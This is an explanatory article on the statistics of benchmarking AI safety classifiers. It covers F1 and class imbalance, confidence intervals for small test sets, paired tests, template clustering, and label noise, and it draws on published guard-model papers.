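# Statistical Rigor and Selective Reporting in Benchmarks of AI Safety Classifiers

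## How is a safety classifier tested?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a model that labels a prompt or an AI response as safe or harmful. Some companies use one to screen prompts before they reach a chatbot, or to block harmful responses before they reach the user. Others run one over stored conversation logs and send whatever it flags to human reviewers. The papers that introduce these models mostly support their claims with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of labeled examples and a scoring rule. The existing models that the new one is compared with are called its baselines.

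### Prompts and responses

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model that Meta built from its language model Llama 2. The model reads a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", with codes for any categories violated. The probability it gives to the first word serves as its score.

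Prompt classification means judging the user's message, and response classification means judging the assistant's. The two judgments can differ within one exchange. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a safe prompt, but the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmful prompt that can get a safe response. A user asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password, and one model declines while another starts listing steps.

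The same researchers had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts. The label on the prompt matched the label on the response in only 50.46% of 41,944 pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, partly because two of the four prompt sources used "malicious" to mean an attempt to smuggle instructions into the model rather than a request for something harmful. Still, a classifier's good score on prompts is weak evidence of how well it classifies responses, and papers usually report the two in separate columns.

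Some newer guards score a response piece by piece while the chatbot is still writing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) turns these scores into one verdict by counting the response as harmful if its rule is triggered at any point.

### From labels to a score

Take a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 200 of them harmful. A classifier flags 160 of the harmful prompts and 40 of the 800 safe ones. Four numbers describe how it did:

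- Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags: 160 of 200, or 0.80.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags: 40 of 800, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 160 of 200 flags, or 0.80.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is also 0.80.

Papers often multiply F1 by 100, so a score of 0.80 appears as 80.0. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier with very low precision cannot get a high F1 through recall alone. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard for Chinese text, gives the usual reason for preferring F1 to accuracy, which is that accuracy misleads when one class is much larger than the other. In Mishra and colleagues' data, a classifier that never flagged anything would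 be right about 96% of the time.

All four numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which a classifier calls an item harmful. Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer items, which lowers both the false positive rate and recall. How much recall falls varies widely between models. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares the researchers' own guard with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, on their company's benchmark. At default settings, the two had nearly the same F1 on requests, 88.8 and 88.5. When the researchers set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items, their guard caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. They explain that a reasoning model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold without missing many more harmful requests. A team with few human reviewers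 would care far more about the second comparison than the first.

The choice of threshold can also change the headline result. Lenin and colleagues estimate that picking a separate threshold for each benchmark inflates average F1 by about three points. They used a single rule throughout, reasoning that in deployment there is no way to tell which benchmark a message resembles.

A classifier can also be evaluated across all thresholds instead of at just one. Each threshold gives a pair of recall and precision values, and together these pairs form the precision-recall curve. The area under that curve (AUPRC) is 1 for a perfect classifier and close to the share of harmful items for one that scores items at random, so a small area is hard to interpret without knowing that share. On a test set with 3.56% harmful pairs, Mishra and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.052 for a retrained Llama Guard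 that saw only the prompt, which is hardly better than guessing. When it also saw the response, the AUPRC was 0.885. Inan and colleagues also used AUPRC, but could not compute it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's moderation service because neither supplied the necessary probabilities. Many later papers report F1.

### The share of harmful items

If half of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, the same classifier would still catch 80% of the harmful prompts (400 of 500) and flag 5% of the safe ones (25 of 500). Precision would rise to 0.94 and F1 to about 0.86, only because the share of harmful prompts had changed.

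The table below repeats the calculation for other shares and adds another classifier that catches more harmful prompts (recall 0.95) but also flags more safe ones (false positive rate 15%).

| Harmful prompts per 1,000 | Harmful prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged | Precision | F1 | F1 of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
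| 500 | 400 | 25 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The rival classifier has the lower F1 score when fewer than about a third of the prompts are harmful, and the higher score above that share. F1 can therefore rank the two classifiers only for a given share of harmful prompts.

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, set out why this happens. Recall looks only at harmful items and the false positive rate only at safe ones, so neither moves when the mix changes. Precision draws on both groups:

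precision = (recall × share) / (recall × share + false positive rate × (1 − share))

where "share" is the fraction of items that are harmful. F1 and AUPRC inherit the dependence, and Brabec and colleagues show that two classifiers can trade places on either measure. They also point out that an author could exploit this by choosing a share at which the favored classifier wins. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) derives the same relationship and remarks that its consequence for the curve "seems not to be well known".

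The effect appears in current results. Ovalle and colleagues removed items from public benchmarks when the labels conflicted with their own policy, then averaged F1 across the benchmarks. Their guard scored slightly below the best general-purpose reasoning model. When they duplicated items from the smaller class until each set was half harmful and half safe, their guard scored highest.

Public benchmarks differ widely in their share of harmful prompts. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests its guard model on five prompt sets, and the harmful share is about 13% in ToxicChat, 31% in OpenAI's moderation set, 65% in Aegis, and 100% in SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts. A program that flags every message gets a perfect F1 on a harmful-only set, because the set contains nothing to flag wrongly. Calculated from the published counts, that program's average F1 across all five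 sets would be 69.7. *WILDGUARD* reports an average of 74.4 for the original Llama Guard, only 4.7 points higher, and 41.8 for OpenAI's moderation service.

Models in the same column face the same mix of harmful and harmless messages, so it is reasonable to compare their F1 scores, as long as the reader remembers that a ranking for one mix may not hold for another. It is not reasonable to compare F1 across columns or apply it to live traffic, where harmful messages may be far rarer. Brabec and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which is to measure recall and the false positive rate as exactly as possible and publish both, so that readers can work out precision for whatever share of harmful messages they expect.

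### Which way the errors go

Even with the mix held fixed, a single score combines two errors with very different consequences, flagging safe content and missing harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measures them separately. It takes about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half safe, and has every model decide whether to flag each item. Llama-3.1-8B, a general chat model, flagged 85% of the safe items. OLMo-2-7B, also a general chat model, flagged only 10% of the safe items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

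Those two have mediocre overall accuracy, 54% and 68%, so a reader might avoid both anyway. Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini are a better example because both score about 86%. Qwen2.5-32B flags 19% of safe items and misses 9% of harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini flags 10% of safe items and misses 19% of harmful ones.

Dedicated guards show the same spread. On six of the seven sources, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of safe items and missed 35% of harmful ones, while Google's ShieldGemma flagged 4% and missed 50%. WildGuard's two error rates were closer, at 13% and 11%, although its training data overlapped with one of the sources. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it missed were ones it wasn't designed to catch.

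Hu also computed which model's errors would do the least harm overall at different shares of harmful content. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm and at most 5% of content is harmful, OLMo does best, even though it misses more than half of the harmful content. If a miss is ten times as bad, OLMo does best only when the harmful share falls to about 1%.

These profiles can change with the answer labels and the benchmark. The general chat models answered by choosing a letter, A for flag and B for don't flag. With those labels, OLMo flagged 3% of safe items on one source and missed 80% of harmful ones. When Hu swapped the letters, it flagged 73% and missed 2%. With one fixed rule, the guard HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 4.9% of safe responses and missed 30.1% of harmful ones on WildGuard's test set, but flagged 27.0% and missed 7.9% on Aegis 2.0.

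### How the tables grew

The main results table in the Llama Guard paper has twelve scores, from testing Llama Guard and two commercial moderation services on four sets of data. Two are the prompts and the responses from Meta's internal test set, and two are public prompt sets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. Llama Guard led clearly on the internal set (0.945 against 0.764 for OpenAI's service on prompts), which used the same harm categories as its training data. On OpenAI's set, it scored 0.847, slightly behind the 0.856 of OpenAI's own service.

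By mid-2024, benchmark comparisons had grown much larger. Rao and colleagues released their own human-labeled test set, WildGuardTest, and also used ten public benchmarks by their count. The paper lists nine, and the total is ten only if one set of responses is counted twice, once for harm and once for refusals. The public benchmark results for harm alone fill 83 table cells.

The Qwen Team (2025) generally followed WildGuard's setup in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and claimed top performance on eight of "14 public English benchmarks". These are seven prompt columns and seven response columns drawn from eleven data sets, one of which the team made. The English tables cover seven baselines and three sizes of the new model in two modes each, for a total of 182 F1 scores before averaging. The report also includes Chinese and multilingual tables.

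Papers from 2026 have largely used the same datasets. *ConsisGuard* (2026) reports ten columns of results, all on datasets that Rao and colleagues had already used. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports nine, mostly on the same datasets. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports on the same seven prompt sets as the Qwen Team, and its successor on six of the seven response sets, alongside 17 baselines whose scores come largely from earlier reports. Reusing benchmarks keeps papers comparable, and copying scores saves a lot of computing, but any flaw in a dataset or an early measurement is then repeated in later papers.

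### Chance, and what else can go wrong

Most cells in these tables contain only a score. If the benchmark's makers had drawn a different 200 harmful prompts from the same source, the classifier in the example might have caught 153 or 168 of them. This variation is called sampling error, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in a measured score as a range. Researchers compute it from the sample, using a method whose ranges would contain the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%, over many repeated samples. For a classifier with 160 catches out of 200, the interval for the catch rate runs from about 0.74 to 0.85. In a comparison by Mishra and colleagues, the best classifier had an AUPRC of 0.885, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.93. The other four scored between 0.646 and 0.706 with overlapping intervals, so the researchers declined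 to rank them. Models with overlapping intervals may still differ. A paired test, which compares two models on the same items and uses those that only one of them gets right, can sometimes detect a difference that is unclear from separate intervals.

Such a test usually yields a p-value, which is the probability that a test set of this size would show a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two classifiers were equally good. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The p-value is not the probability that the classifiers are equal, and it does not measure whether the gap is big enough to matter. People misread p-values so often that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide to the errors, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results,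 and confidence intervals*, found the same errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

Confidence intervals and p-values account for chance in which test items were sampled, but a results table can mislead in other ways. Annotators may disagree about what counts as harmful, so a classifier can lose points for agreeing with the minority. More comparisons produce more chance findings (multiplicity), so in a table of 182 scores, some model will lead somewhere by accident. Researchers can choose among defensible ways of scoring, filtering or comparing, even after they have seen which model is winning (analytic flexibility). They can also leave out benchmarks or baselines that turned out badly (selective reporting). Because everyone tests on the same public sets, developers build new models knowing how earlier ones scored on them (adaptive reuse), and test items or close copies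 can end up in the training data (contamination).

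## How precise is a score from a few hundred labeled examples?

The uncertainty in a score depends on how many items of the relevant kind the test set contains. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, recall is calculated from the 200 harmful ones and the false positive rate from the 800 safe ones. Public benchmarks can be much smaller. Rao and colleagues list 126 safe prompts in Aegis, 100 harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, and 78 harmful responses in XSTest-Resp, which they built by having language models answer the prompts from an older benchmark.

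The methods below treat test items as a random sample from a larger population. Miller (2024) makes this assumption explicit in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where the questions come from an imaginary, infinite pool and the score estimates how the model would do on the whole pool. If people wrote the test items by hand, the pool is everything they might have written, which may look nothing like the messages a deployed chatbot receives. The methods also assume that the labels are correct.

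### Three intervals for a proportion

Recall and the false positive rate are both proportions. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion, based on the normal distribution, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of items. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one. For 160 catches in 200 harmful prompts, the interval runs from 0.745 to 0.855, which is fine.

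The formula works poorly near 0% and 100% because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed share alone. If a classifier misses none of 100 prompts, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, even though the classifier could still miss other prompts. If it misses one, the interval for its miss rate starts below zero.

The Wilson interval avoids this by working backward from possible true rates. For each candidate rate, it computes the standard error that this rate would produce, and it keeps the candidate if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two end points gives, with z = 1.96,

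center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

The interval's center is slightly closer to 50% than the observed share is, and its width is never zero. For a classifier that catches 160 of 200 examples, the interval is 74% to 85%.

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution instead of an approximation. Suppose a classifier misses k of n prompts. The lower end of the 95% interval is the miss rate at which k or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval covers the true miss rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

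The choice of interval matters most for good classifiers. Suppose a classifier with a true miss rate of 1% is tested on 100 harmful prompts. In about 37% of such tests it will miss none of them, and the normal interval will then run from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. Under the binomial distribution, the normal interval contains the true rate in about 63% of these tests, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval and 98% for the exact interval.

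In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small test sets with known true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. They tested the normal interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. With 100 items, the 95% normal interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one and consider the exact interval too cautious, but some extra caution seems right for a claim that a guard almost never misses.

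Miller recommends the normal interval for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. But the scores in many columns of guard-model tables are based on far fewer.

### One missed prompt in a hundred

SimpleSafetyTests has 100 handwritten prompts on subjects such as child abuse, suicide and scams. All of them are harmful, so precision is always 1 and F1 is 2 × recall / (1 + recall). One missed prompt gives a recall of 99% and an F1 of 99.5%. Each further miss lowers F1 by about half a percentage point.

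The table converts some published scores back into misses and gives the 95% interval for each miss rate, in percent. The scores for GPT-4, WildGuard and Llama Guard come from Rao and colleagues, and the score for Llama Guard 4 comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

| Model | F1 | Prompts missed | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.6 |
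| WildGuard | 99.5 | 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.4 | 0.03 to 5.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 98.0 | 4 | 0.2 to 7.8 | 1.6 to 9.8 | 1.1 to 9.9 |
| Llama Guard | 93.0 | 13 | 6.4 to 19.6 | 7.8 to 21.0 | 7.1 to 21.2 |

A perfect score on this set is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. If the true rate is r, the chance of no misses in 100 independent prompts is (1 − r)^100, which falls to 5% when r is 3.0%. This one-sided limit puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, whereas the intervals in the table put 2.5% on each side and so reach a little higher. More generally, after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

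In the English prompt table of the Qwen report, ten of the 13 rows have F1 scores between 97.4 and 100.0 on SimpleSafetyTests, which correspond to five missed prompts at most. None of the differences among these ten is large enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, even with the paired test described below. That test can distinguish a model from one with a perfect score only if the model misses at least six prompts, for an F1 of 96.9 or lower. The benchmark can still identify a weak guard, such as ShieldGemma's 9B version, whose score of 83.7 works out to 28 missed prompts.

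### Supporting a very low false positive rate

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% means 1,000 wrongly flagged messages a day for a service that handles a million safe ones. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs enough safe items that a classifier with a rate of exactly 0.1% would be unlikely to get through them all without an error:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

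About 3,000 safe items would be enough if none of them caused a false alarm. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 4,750 items, and two raise it to about 6,300.

A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, would still fail this test 78% of the time by raising at least one false alarm in 3,000 items. A tester who expects a rate near 0.05% should plan for many more than 3,000 items.

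Among the benchmarks Rao and colleagues list, ToxicChat has the most safe prompts, with 2,491. If a classifier flagged none of them, the upper limit on its false positive rate would be 0.12%. With the 946 safe prompts in Rao and colleagues' own test set, the limit would be 0.32%, and with the 126 in Aegis it would be 2.4%. Real classifiers make errors on these sets, so their limits are higher.

### An interval for F1

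F1 is not a proportion of anything. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

where a hit is a harmful item that the classifier flags. The number below the line changes from sample to sample along with the number above it, so neither Wilson's formula nor the exact method applies. The usual substitute is the bootstrap, which uses the test set itself as a stand-in for the population:

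1. List every item with its correct label and the classifier's verdict.
2. Draw as many items from the list as it contains, at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute F1 on this new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the results, cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, and report the range that remains.

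Bowyer and colleagues also derive a direct approximation for large samples, in which the standard error of F1 is the square root of F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). In the example with 160 hits, 40 misses and 40 false alarms, F1 is 0.80 and the standard error is 0.022, so the interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.84. The formula doesn't include the 760 safe prompts that the classifier correctly left alone, so adding thousands of easy safe prompts enlarges a benchmark without making F1 any more certain.

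The bootstrap fails in the same way as the normal interval when a classifier makes no errors on the test set. Every resampled set is also free of errors, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than they should have.

Their Bayesian alternative adds 1 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes), draws a few thousand sets of true proportions that could plausibly have produced such counts, and computes F1 for each set. It did well in the simulations, though the simulated true proportions came from the same distribution the method assumes. With other distributions, it generally did at least as well as the normal interval, and often better.

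### Comparing two classifiers on the same items

Rao and colleagues report that WildGuard beat GPT-4 on two of four public benchmarks for response harm. One lead was 0.2 points of F1 on 602 responses. The other was on XSTest-Resp, where WildGuard scored 94.7 and GPT-4 scored 91.3.

XSTest-Resp has 446 responses with harm labels, 78 of them harmful. (The main text reverses the counts, giving 368 harmful and 78 benign, but the appendix gives 78 harmful, and 368 can't be right because 178 of the responses are refusals.) With so few harmful items, we can work backward from the published F1 scores to the errors that would produce them. WildGuard's 94.7 fits only two combinations, six misses with two false alarms or seven misses with one, so it made 8 errors. GPT-4's 91.3 fits ten misses and three false alarms, or 13 errors. It could also have made 14, since five misses and nine false alarms give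 exactly 91.25, which could round to 91.3. WildGuard's lead of 3.4 points is therefore a difference of five or six responses.

The approximate formula gives intervals of about 91 to 98 for WildGuard and 87 to 96 for GPT-4. These intervals overlap, but a paired test may still detect a difference. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the models are compared item by item. In one of Miller's examples, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance.

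McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong verdicts. Let b be the number of items that only the first model got wrong, and c the number that only the second got wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each of these b + c items is like the toss of a fair coin. The exact p-value is twice the probability of getting min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses, capped at 1.

The published scores fix the number of errors each model made, but not how many they had in common, and Rao and colleagues do not report the overlap. For 8 errors against 13, the possibilities include:

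| Errors in common | Only WildGuard wrong | Only GPT-4 wrong | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 0.06 |

If GPT-4 made 14 errors, the p-value is between 0.07 and 0.29, because one model's miss cannot be the same error as the other's false alarm, so the two models could share at most seven errors. No possible overlap in their errors brings the p-value below 0.05. WildGuard may well be the better model on this kind of response, but the published scores are not enough to establish that.

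McNemar's test compares error counts, not F1 scores. To test a gap in F1, a researcher can bootstrap the items, keeping both models' verdicts with each one, then compute the gap in each resampled set and check whether the resulting interval includes zero. Both methods need each model's verdict on each item, so publishing those verdicts would let any reader run the comparison. Both also assume a single comparison chosen in advance, so a table with dozens of comparisons needs a stricter standard.

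### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison at the 5% level, Miller's formula for the number of items is, in its simplest form,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / gap²

where v is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' scores. In Miller's example v is 1/9, and detecting a gap of three percentage points takes about 969 questions. The gap enters as a square, so detecting half the gap takes four times as many.

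When each verdict is simply right or wrong, v is the share of items that only one of the models gets right, minus the square of the accuracy gap. On XSTest-Resp, WildGuard led by about 1.1 points in accuracy (8 errors against 13 on 446 responses). Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take roughly 700 to 2,900 responses, depending on how many errors the models share.

The same arithmetic applies to current results. Ovalle and colleagues give no interval in their main text for their guard's 0.3-point lead over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in F1 on requests. If two models differ in correctness on 10% of items, detecting a 0.3-point difference in accuracy takes about 87,000 items. The number for F1 would be somewhat different, but no human-labeled safety benchmark discussed so far is close to that size. In their comparison at a matched false positive rate, the guard's recall was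 32 points higher, and detecting a gap that large takes no more than about 50 harmful requests.

Averaging several runs per item can increase statistical power without adding items. Some models, especially those that reason before answering, can give different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next, and averaging removes part of that noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. The gain levels off with more runs, however, and averaging cannot make up for a narrow choice of questions.

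### No significant difference is not equality

A small test set makes it easy to find "no significant difference" between a new classifier and an expensive alternative, because it can reliably detect only the largest differences. Showing that two models perform about equally requires an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests against the possibility that the new model is worse by more than the margin, and the other against the possibility that it is better by more than the margin. If the tests reject both possibilities, the models count as equivalent within that margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

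Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *CG-Probes* and reported the result even though it was unflattering. They built a classifier that needs little compute to grade the urgency of cancer patients' questions to a hospital assistant, and compared it with larger language models on 90 real queries, each graded by two oncologists. They measured agreement with the oncologists using weighted kappa, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalizes larger disagreements more. On medical urgency, their classifier scored 0.65 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.64.

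The bootstrap interval for the difference included zero, as it did for psychological urgency and for both comparisons with the larger gpt-oss-120b. But with only 89 items, the equivalence test could show only that the difference was within 0.18. A rival score of either 0.50 or 0.80 would fall within that margin. The researchers therefore claimed "competitiveness, not equivalence". Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a margin of 0.09 would take about 360 real queries, and a margin of 0.05 would take more than 1,100.

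The same study shows that a small sample can be enough to compare two classifiers but too small to measure the miss rate of either one precisely. On 28 real queries that a language model had labeled as clear emergencies, the new classifier missed none and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed eight. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.008, which is good evidence that the new classifier misses fewer emergencies of this kind. But zero misses in 28 is also consistent with a true miss rate of about 10%. In the smaller group of nine emergencies that the oncologists had labeled, zero misses is consistent with a rate of 28%. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the classifier needs to know its miss rate, which 28 queries leave very uncertain. The new classifier also escalated 19.5% of 133 harmless queries, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b escalated none.

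### Prompts that share a template

Every calculation so far treats each item as independent evidence, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. For example, an author may write one template ("How do I make ___ at home?") and fill the blank in ten ways. A classifier that recognizes one version will probably recognize the other nine, so the ten prompts provide little more information than one.

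Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. Suppose the 200 harmful prompts in the running example came from 20 templates with ten versions each, and ρ was 0.5. The design effect would be 5.5, so the 200 prompts would be as informative as about 36 independent ones. The interval for a recall of 0.80 would widen from 0.74–0.85 to 0.64–0.90.

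In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how drawing math problems from fewer templates affects a score's precision. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals were about as narrow as with 100, but they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between problems from the same source (ρ) varies a great deal between benchmarks. It was about 0.74 for these templates but only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same code repository, so for safety prompts it has to be estimated from safety data.

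Clustered standard errors correct for such families after the fact. Miller's formula starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of items in the same family:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs in the same family, of (sᵢ − mean)(sⱼ − mean)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model got item i right and 0 otherwise. When the model tends to get whole families of items right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. The same correction works for the difference between two models' scores.

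The correction can also make the standard error smaller. In the SafeRLHF benchmark, Rao and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response. A classifier that used only the prompt would give both responses the same verdict and be right about one of them. Its accuracy would be 50% in any sample of pairs, so its standard error would be zero, but the ordinary formula would give 1.1 points.

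Clustered standard errors need a fair number of families. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them were still too narrow on small data sets. In Qiu's ten-template case, a bootstrap that resampled whole templates reached only 85% coverage, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Estimating ρ from other questions and widening the ordinary interval accordingly raised coverage to 93%. Anyone building a new benchmark can avoid most of the problem by writing more templates with fewer versions of each. At a correlation as high as the one Qiu measured, going from five versions per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

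## What does a score mean when people disagree about the labels?

The intervals and paired tests described so far assume that every label is correct. But labels on safety benchmarks are often majority votes among people who disagree a good deal.

### How WildGuardTest got its labels

Rao and colleagues started their test set with 1,725 pairs, each made of a machine-written prompt and a language model's response. Three crowd workers judged whether each prompt was harmful, whether the response was a refusal, and whether the response was harmful. They could also answer "unsure". The majority answer became the label, and the researchers dropped items on which no two workers agreed.

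They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer, averaged over the items. Chance agreement is the share of pairs that would match if everyone answered at random in the same overall proportions. On a scale that compares the two, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, WildGuardTest's annotators reached 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for response harm.

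Annotators agreed more often on responses than on prompts, even though the kappa for responses is lower. About 46% of the prompts are harmful, so two labels assigned at random in that proportion would match about half the time, and a kappa of 0.55 means that two annotators agreed on roughly 78% of prompts. Only 17% of the responses are harmful, which raises chance agreement to 72%, so a kappa of 0.50 means that they agreed on about 86% of responses.

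The same kappa is consistent with very different error rates for the majority label. If all prompts are equally hard and annotators err independently, 22% disagreement implies that each annotator is wrong on about 13% of prompts and the majority on about 4.5%. If annotators are always right on easy prompts and guess on hard ones, the same disagreement implies that they guess on about 45% of prompts and the majority is wrong on 22%. The real error rate is probably somewhere in between, plus any mistakes that all three annotators share, which can't be detected from any agreement statistic.

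### Rechecking only the disagreements

After the vote, the researchers ran GPT-4 on the whole set and rechecked the items where its answer differed from the label. They do not report how many labels they changed. In an audit of 500 items from their training data, GPT-4 had matched the human vote on 92% of prompt-harm labels, 82% of response-harm labels and 95% of refusal labels. At the 82% rate, the recheck would have covered about 310 of the 1,725 response-harm labels.

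In medical testing, this practice is called discrepant resolution, and the US regulator, the FDA, advises against using its results to estimate a test's accuracy. The recheck can remove GPT-4's apparent errors but cannot add any, because it covers only the cases where GPT-4 and the annotators disagree. If both give the same wrong label, GPT-4 gets credit for a correct answer.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. GPT-4 and a rival model each classify 900 items correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the label errors. Both score 82% against these labels. Reviewers then recheck only the labels that differ from GPT-4's answers, and they make no mistakes. They correct 90 of the wrong labels and miss the 10 that match GPT-4's own errors. GPT-4 now scores 91.0% and the rival 89.2%, a gap of 1.8 points between two equally accurate models.

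A classifier that resembles GPT-4 would get part of this advantage. WildGuard is an obvious candidate, because Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check or assign many of its training labels. But the effect seems limited. GPT-4's own F1 on response harm was only 77.3, so the researchers must have kept many human labels that GPT-4 disagreed with. Two HarmBench classifiers also learned from GPT-4's answers, and they scored only 45.7 and 60.1 on the same responses. On prompts, WildGuard scored 88.9 against 78.5 for the best open baseline. That gap is too large for this kind of bias to explain, though the bias could explain a lead of one or two points.

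*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also notes that researchers typically recommend against the practice because it produces biased estimates. The FDA's remedy is to recheck at least some of the items on which the two sources agreed. For WildGuardTest, that would have meant rechecking a random sample of the labels that matched GPT-4's.

### What wrong labels do to a comparison

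Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the classifier does. A classifier with true accuracy a gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, because with only two possible labels two wrong answers match. Its measured accuracy is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

When we subtract one classifier's score from another's, the added e cancels, leaving the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. The table shows the effect on two classifiers with true accuracies of 95% and 90%.

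| Label error rate | Perfect classifier's score | Measured scores | Measured gap | Items needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95.0% and 90.0% | 5.0 points | 1× |
| 5% | 95% | 90.5% and 86.0% | 4.5 points | about 1.2× |
| 15% | 85% | 81.5% and 78.0% | 3.5 points | about 2× |

The last column follows from the sample-size formula for paired tests, so label error makes the problem of small test sets worse.

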